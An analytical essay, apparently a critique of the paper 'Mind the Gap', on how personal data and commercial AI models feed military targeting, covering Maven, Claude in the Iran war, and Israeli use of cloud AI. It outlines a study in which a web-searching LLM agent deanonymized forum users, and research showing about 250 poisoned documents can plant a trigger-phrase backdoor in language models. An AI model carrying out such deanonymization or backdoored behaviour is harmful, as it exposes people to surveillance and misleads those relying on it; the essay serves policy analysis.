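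Newer work on language models gives AI Now's argument better support. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the invented details of 400 people, then used five unlearning methods to try to make it forget a subset of them. Many such methods penalise the model for giving the right answer, which pushes that answer to the bottom of its ranking of possible next characters. Hu and colleagues read the ranking from the bottom and, with one method, recovered up to 97 percent of the postcodes the model was supposed to have forgotten. They needed full access to the model, so the danger is greatest where a developer releases the weights.

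*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) reports less complete recovery from models that handle both images and text. After unlearning, addresses were recoverable in 32 percent of cases and ID numbers in about 31 percent. Gender was always recoverable, though common traits are easy to guess. Some models that could no longer state a person's attribute could still name the person who had it. This matters for surveillance because an analyst often starts with a trait and looks for the person.

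*Mind the Gap*'s doubts about unlearning were justified, though the study it cited was weak evidence that they apply to foundation models. How much this matters for targeting depends on how much useful personal data the model held before unlearning, and it probably held very little about someone like Novak.

### Identifying people from what they write

Models are much better at identifying people from text that a user supplies. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a model summarise each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise mostly declined to guess.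 Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

People who link to their own LinkedIn page are not hiding their identity, and Lermen and colleagues say these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. They also tested their agent on 33 scientists from a set of interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details partly redacted. The agent appeared to identify nine of them correctly, though nobody could fully verify the matches.

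The attack would probably still have mostly worked if the training data had contained nothing about these people. The agent might have recognised some of them, since its training data probably included Hacker News, but it found much of its evidence by searching the web. Results in related tests also improved when the models spent longer reasoning, which memory alone wouldn't explain.

*Mind the Gap* gives a similar example. Someone connected smart glasses to a commercial face-recognition service, which found web pages showing a stranger's face, and a foundation model then inferred the stranger's name and job from those pages. The paper cites this to show that the danger of models trained on citizens' data is no longer hypothetical. But the personal data came from the face-recognition service and the web, and the model only had to read it.

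Inference is a real danger for Novak. Her posts mention a small haulage firm, deliveries to a base and her daughter's handball team. These details may be enough for an agent to connect her pseudonym with the firm's website. The hostile service would then know who she is, what she does and what she says about delivery schedules, but not where she is tonight. About one in ten of the agent's identifications in the Hacker News test was wrong, which is roughly the error rate that Israeli officers reported for Lavender.

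### Armies with data of their own

A state that wants to find people usually has better sources than the personal data a chatbot has memorised. Privacy International's *How Data Drives the Militarisation of Tech* describes armies using intercepted calls, hacked devices and aerial surveillance to build and run their systems. Armies can also buy data. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* recounts press reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the US military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. Such data is recent, unlike text memorised in training, and it covers people who have never posted anything online.

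Whittaker told Defense One that Ukraine can't build a system like Lavender because it lacks detailed surveillance data on Russians. If that's right, the personal data in commercial models, which Ukraine can use like anyone else, is evidently no substitute for such surveillance data.

States also used such data to kill people long before they had language models. Just Security quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, as saying "we kill people based on metadata", an apparent reference to drone strikes under President Obama.

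Khlaaf and colleagues argue that foundation models turn scattered personal data into "determinations and insights" about people. According to Just Security, older intelligence software mostly linked records that shared a name or phone number, and analysts had to sort the material first. A language model, it says, can instead read raw messages and reports, infer what they don't state, and search a whole population for everyone who seems to hold a certain view. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has likewise warned that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life.

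This is a good argument about models but a weaker one about the personal data in their training sets. Models probably get some of their skill with slang, hints and job titles from the vast amount of ordinary people's writing they trained on. But they would keep that skill if developers removed every phone number, including Novak's, from the data.

An army with its own surveillance data could learn from Novak's phone where she sleeps, when she drives to the base and whom she meets, and a model could summarise her messages in seconds. None of this would give the army a sound reason to attack her, because she is a civilian and doing a supplier's accounts doesn't make her a lawful target. If a model labelled her a threat, that label would also be very hard to check. As Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out, if a flagged person never carries out an attack,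 nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something else prevented the attack.

Personal data can therefore pass through a commercial model onto a target list, but it mostly enters when someone uses the model. The training set matters much less than *Mind the Gap* suggests, which affects how much its data proposals could achieve.

### Removing personal data from training sets

The first proposal is to treat personal data in training sets as a national security risk. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest building on privacy cases, such as the US Federal Trade Commission's action over Amazon's Alexa and the Italian regulator's complaint against ChatGPT. No government appears to have adopted the idea as a security measure. Subramani and colleagues urge developers to filter personal data aggressively before training, but Nazare and colleagues note that this filtering has scaled poorly to huge collections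 of web text.

How well filtering could work depends on what it is meant to stop. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody can deduce one person's social insurance number from another's, whereas knowledge of cyberattacks overlaps with ordinary security knowledge. Filtering should therefore work fairly well at keeping a model from memorising phone numbers. It would probably do little to stop a model from identifying people by their writing, because that skill, like hacking, draws on general knowledge.

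### Extending data controls to models

The fourth proposal is that governments should extend their limits on data flows to models trained on the data. President Biden's February 2024 order on bulk personal data, Executive Order 14117, did not do this. The Justice Department's rule under the order, most of which took effect in April 2025, bars or restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to six countries, including China and Russia. The threshold for "bulk" varies by type of data, from more than 1,000 devices for location records to more than 100,000 people for basic identifiers.

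The rule does cover some models. In one example, a US company trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells access to its parent company in a country of concern. The sale is illegal if the company knows, or should know, that users can get the chatbot to reproduce the data. Under the rule, licensing a chatbot does not by itself necessarily give access to its training data. The rule also exempts information lawfully and widely available to the public, which includes much of the web text used to train language models.

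The Justice Department has adopted a narrow version of the fourth proposal, aimed at models that leak their training data. If Novak were American, the rule could help keep a broker from selling her location history to Russia. It wouldn't stop a Russian analyst from using a commercial model to identify her from her forum posts. Whittaker told Defense One that broader US privacy laws would reduce adversaries' access to the data that goes into models and to what can be extracted from them. Such laws would probably do more good by shrinking the market in location data than by changing what models memorise.

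### Limits on what governments may buy and search

The fifth proposal would limit the purposes for which governments may use personal data, particularly data they buy that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location history. The Court extended this reasoning to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Agencies maintain that neither ruling applies when they buy the data from a broker.

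In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act to close this gap, but the Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was pending in July 2026. Meanwhile, the executive branch has loosened its own rules. In June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. Its replacement requires such uses to respect Americans' privacy but doesn't explain how.

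There are similar arguments about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA target foreigners abroad and, in doing so, collect Americans' messages with them. It lapsed in June 2026 amid disputes in Congress, but the programme was still running in July under earlier court approvals. Just Security argues that language models weaken its safeguards. Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", but a model may work out the name from context. Rules on searching for Americans apply when an analyst types in a name or an email address, but an analyst may find the same person by asking a model who is organising a protest.

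These limits would mostly protect Americans, but people on an American target list are far more likely to be foreigners. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, notes that US constitutional law does not restrict surveillance of foreigners abroad, and that even Anthropic's objections to military surveillance covered only domestic surveillance. Irion wants binding international rules on AI surveillance and narrower national security exceptions in treaties, which would go well beyond either bill in Congress.

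## Commercial models in war and the case for separate military models

The Israeli military was feeding its own intelligence to American commercial models months before *Mind the Gap* appeared. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) is an Associated Press investigation that drew on internal company data. It found that in March 2024 the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology reached nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Khlaaf told the reporters this was the first confirmation that armed forces were using commercial models directly in war. Her paper had cited only sales pitches for its claim about present use, so the investigation supports that claim better than the paper's own evidence did.

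The figure of 200 means that use of AI services reached 200 times its starting level, which is unpublished and may have been small. It is not a count of targets, and the records don't show which OpenAI models the military used.

According to an Israeli intelligence officer, the military collects phone calls, texts and audio messages through mass surveillance, then transcribes and translates them using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The officer said analysts search the text, for example for people giving each other directions, and check what they find against the military's in-house targeting systems to work out locations. The commercial tools therefore supply material to systems like Lavender, which rate and list potential targets.

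Mistakes can enter at this early stage. In the full version of the Associated Press investigation, an officer describes an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The software chose the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation missed the error at first. People discussing payments could have ended up on target lists if the officer had not been there. In another case, the only incriminating item in several people's files was a spreadsheet titled "finals", which was an exam list with at least 1,000 students' names. The same officer caught that mistake too. The investigation doesn't identify the software behind either mistake, so neither can be attributed to an OpenAI model.

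The Israeli military replied that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target. It said its AI tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy", and declined to answer detailed questions about American products. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which was buying access to OpenAI's models through Azure. Microsoft declined to comment. In May 2025 it said reviews had found no evidence to date of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza, but added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. That September it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the military was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure.

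### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

Palantir, a data company, builds the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software. The system grew out of Project Maven, which Google left in 2018. Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is ten times what was possible before the system existed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the joint American and Israeli total after a month at 13,000.

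Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, mark possible targets with a yellow box. When an officer picks a target, the software ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel needed. The officer can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

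None of this requires a language model. In November 2024, a month after *Mind the Gap*, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. Claude has since powered Maven's language features, which let officers ask questions in plain English about battlefield data or documents they upload.

Accounts of Claude's role in the Iran conflict vary. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other components and makes the system easier to use, but doesn't recommend targets itself. The same article quotes a Washington Post report that AI tools were helping to "pick targets" and plan bombing missions. Futurism cites a New York Times report whose sources said Claude works with Maven to "identify points of interest" for intelligence officers. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026)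 cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets, but this describes Maven as a whole, not Claude alone.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping agency, said language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop courses of action. An officer who asks such a tool what is happening around a port gets a short answer and may never look at what it leaves out. An anonymous official at the same agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, which seems like more than a convenient interface alone would produce. Claude probably influences which targets officers consider, though none of these accounts identifies a target that Claude proposed and American forces then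 struck.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might explain the mistake. The school's land had once been part of a neighbouring military base. Early speculation blamed AI, but Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who held people responsible.

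A later Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry complicated this. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the inquiry's findings as old intelligence, deep cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on AI. The headline overstates AI's role, since the inquiry reportedly lists it as one of several contributing factors. The specific complaint is that some staff expected Maven to flag the outdated record and it didn't. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. Nothing in these reports implicates Claude.

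### Speed and human checking

Armed forces have a serious case for systems like Maven. They collect far more data than their analysts can review, and nobody watched some of the drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said staff used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as the American cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In principle, analysts could use the time they save to examine each target more closely.

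Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, has said humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot.

The exercise result measures how much a small team could get through, not whether it hit fewer wrong targets, and commanders can use the time saved for more strikes instead of better checks. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli reserves, told the Associated Press that up to 20 people used to take a day or more to review a single airstrike, and that the military now approves hundreds a week. In Iran, a thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though this is not the time spent on each, since many staff work in parallel and would have prepared some targets long before the war. Still, former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the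 humans might be unable to keep up.

Khlaaf answers the military case by arguing that a formal human decision often gives little protection. AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual project made with Airwars and released in July 2026, shows how AI is used at each step from finding a target to attacking it. In a Democracy Now! interview about the project, also titled *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf describes a series of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. The people who are supposed to catch the errors tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, which researchers call automation bias. Khlaaf says this makes the line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice".

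Errors can compound when several programs are used together. Suppose one program translates a call, a second identifies the speaker and a third finds the speaker's location, and each is right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). But this assumes that nobody catches a mistake. An analyst can catch one by listening to the original call or finding another source that contradicts the programs' output. Khlaaf's argument about compounding therefore depends heavily on the argument about automation bias.

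The evidence on bias is mostly testimony, but it comes from people who did the work. Israeli officers described 20-second checks of Lavender's suggestions. The officer who caught the exam list worried that colleagues younger than 20, under pressure to find targets, would jump to conclusions. Mimran thought some people might be lazy and others afraid to contradict the machine and be wrong. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The exam list and the mistranslation show that human checks can work, but errors that slip through are much less likely to reach a reporter, so these cases are not a representative sample.

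### Strikes without a record

Khlaaf says AI systems are often used to "launder accountability", because afterwards nobody can establish whether the machine, its data or its operator was at fault. One American case supports this. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an official said that Project Maven's computer vision had helped identify them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later sent his family a letter of condolence. When reporters asked whether AI had contributed, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of its use. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the AI-assisted strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

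That answer also weakens the military's case, because a force that cannot tell which strikes used AI cannot show that AI made its strikes more accurate. The Israeli military has also claimed that AI made its strikes more accurate, but it gave the Associated Press no figures to support this. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the US began using AI there, and found no evidence that AI reduced it. AI may not have caused the increase, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began. Settling the question would require error rates for comparable strikes with and without AI, which neither military has published.

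### Tracing data and labour

The second proposal in *Mind the Gap* is to make every military AI system traceable, partly to defend against data poisoning. A hostile state could plant web pages that train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. An army would not detect the problem if its tests left out that phrase.

Data poisoning looks more practical now than it did in 2024. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model of any size they tested produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the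 data, which would get harder as training sets grew.

However, gibberish is easy to notice, and a subtle bias in a model's analysis of intelligence may be harder to introduce. The largest models in use also have far more than 13 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case in which poisoned training data misdirected a strike.

Untraced labour raises a similar problem. A careless or hostile image labeller could teach a model to confuse two kinds of vehicle. A buyer who doesn't know who labelled the images, or under what instructions, is unlikely to find the fault by inspecting the finished model.

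Documentation would help most after someone discovers a problem, because engineers could work out which models were trained on the bad source. It would do less to prevent problems, because a record can show where a web page came from but not whether its author was honest, and 250 documents are very hard to find among billions.

Which data the records cover also matters. The information that led to the deaths at Minab was an old entry in the military's own files. Erfan, citing Bloomberg, writes that an analyst noticed as early as 2019 that the site had changed, but logged this in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. A visible date and a list of corrections for each target might have helped, but perfect records of Claude's training data would not have. The best case for traceability now therefore concerns the intelligence that armies put into these systems, along with a log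 of when they use AI at all.

### Whether separate models would be safer

The third proposal is to find out whether military-exclusive models are feasible. A military that chose all its own training data would prevent attackers from poisoning the model through the open web, and it could keep the weights and outputs on its own networks. It would also not depend on a company that might change its terms.

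Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a separate military model could still leak its training data and make mistakes. Israel developed Lavender in-house, for example, and it still had an error rate of about 10 percent. Maven's computer-vision models perform narrow military tasks, yet Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder them.

A bigger difficulty is that military records alone would probably be too narrow to teach a separate language model slang, several languages and enough about the world to interpret an intercepted conversation. Language models are useful for many tasks because they learn from web text, books, code and other broad material, as CSIS explains. If the military added web text, it would bring back much of the poisoning risk and the personal data that the separate model was meant to avoid. It could screen that text more carefully than a company does, but the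 result would be much like a commercial model trained on cleaner data.

Separate military models make more sense for narrow tasks, such as recognising vehicles, where a military has plenty of its own images and can test the results against known answers. *Mind the Gap* recommends only an assessment of their feasibility and accuracy, a modest proposal given how much the Pentagon already relies on commercial models.

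### What the Pentagon chose

The Pentagon has instead expanded its use of commercial models. It put one on classified networks, expanded its work with Anthropic in a July 2025 contract, and in March 2026 decided to make Maven a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. Its request for the 2027 financial year includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. Users can give Maven's language models military data without retraining them, by uploading documents or connecting the software to intelligence feeds, but developers often train or adapt computer-vision models on specialised datasets.

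The Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down in early 2026 over who sets the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. While renegotiating the contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" of the model and wanted to remove terms it had previously accepted, which restricted mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which requires the military's vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Reports at the time suggested that American forces were still using it widely in the bombing of Iran. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and around mid-2026 CSIS described the results as mixed.

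The "supply chain risk" dispute involving Anthropic was over terms of use, whereas the supply chain risks in *Mind the Gap* include poisoned data and undocumented labour. The limits Anthropic defended, on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, would not have addressed the paper's concerns, because they do not cover a decision-support system that helps officers find people abroad. Khlaaf has criticised the attention to companies' "so-called 'red lines'", arguing that it distracts from the unreliability of the models.

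The dispute does add a practical argument for military control. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that other models were hard to connect to classified systems. His remedy was more vendors, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply their technology on classified networks, though CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would run in Maven. Having several suppliers would protect the Pentagon from one company's refusal, but the training data behind each supplier's models would still be undocumented.

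### Whether the spread is still covert

The American military buys commercial models openly, so "covert" is a poor description of most of this. Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic, the Pentagon publishes budget requests for Maven, and Cooper has praised its AI tools in public. OpenAI and Google have openly dropped rules against military work.

The Israeli case comes closer to what Khlaaf and colleagues meant by proliferation through ordinary commercial products. OpenAI could truthfully say it had no partnership with the Israeli military while that military bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft, through a cloud service also sold to ordinary businesses. The purchase did not count as an arms transfer under arms controls, and the public learned its scale from leaked records about a year after the peak. In the American case, the purchase is public, but the use is so hard to see that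 the military could not tell the al-Rawi family whether AI had helped choose the target.
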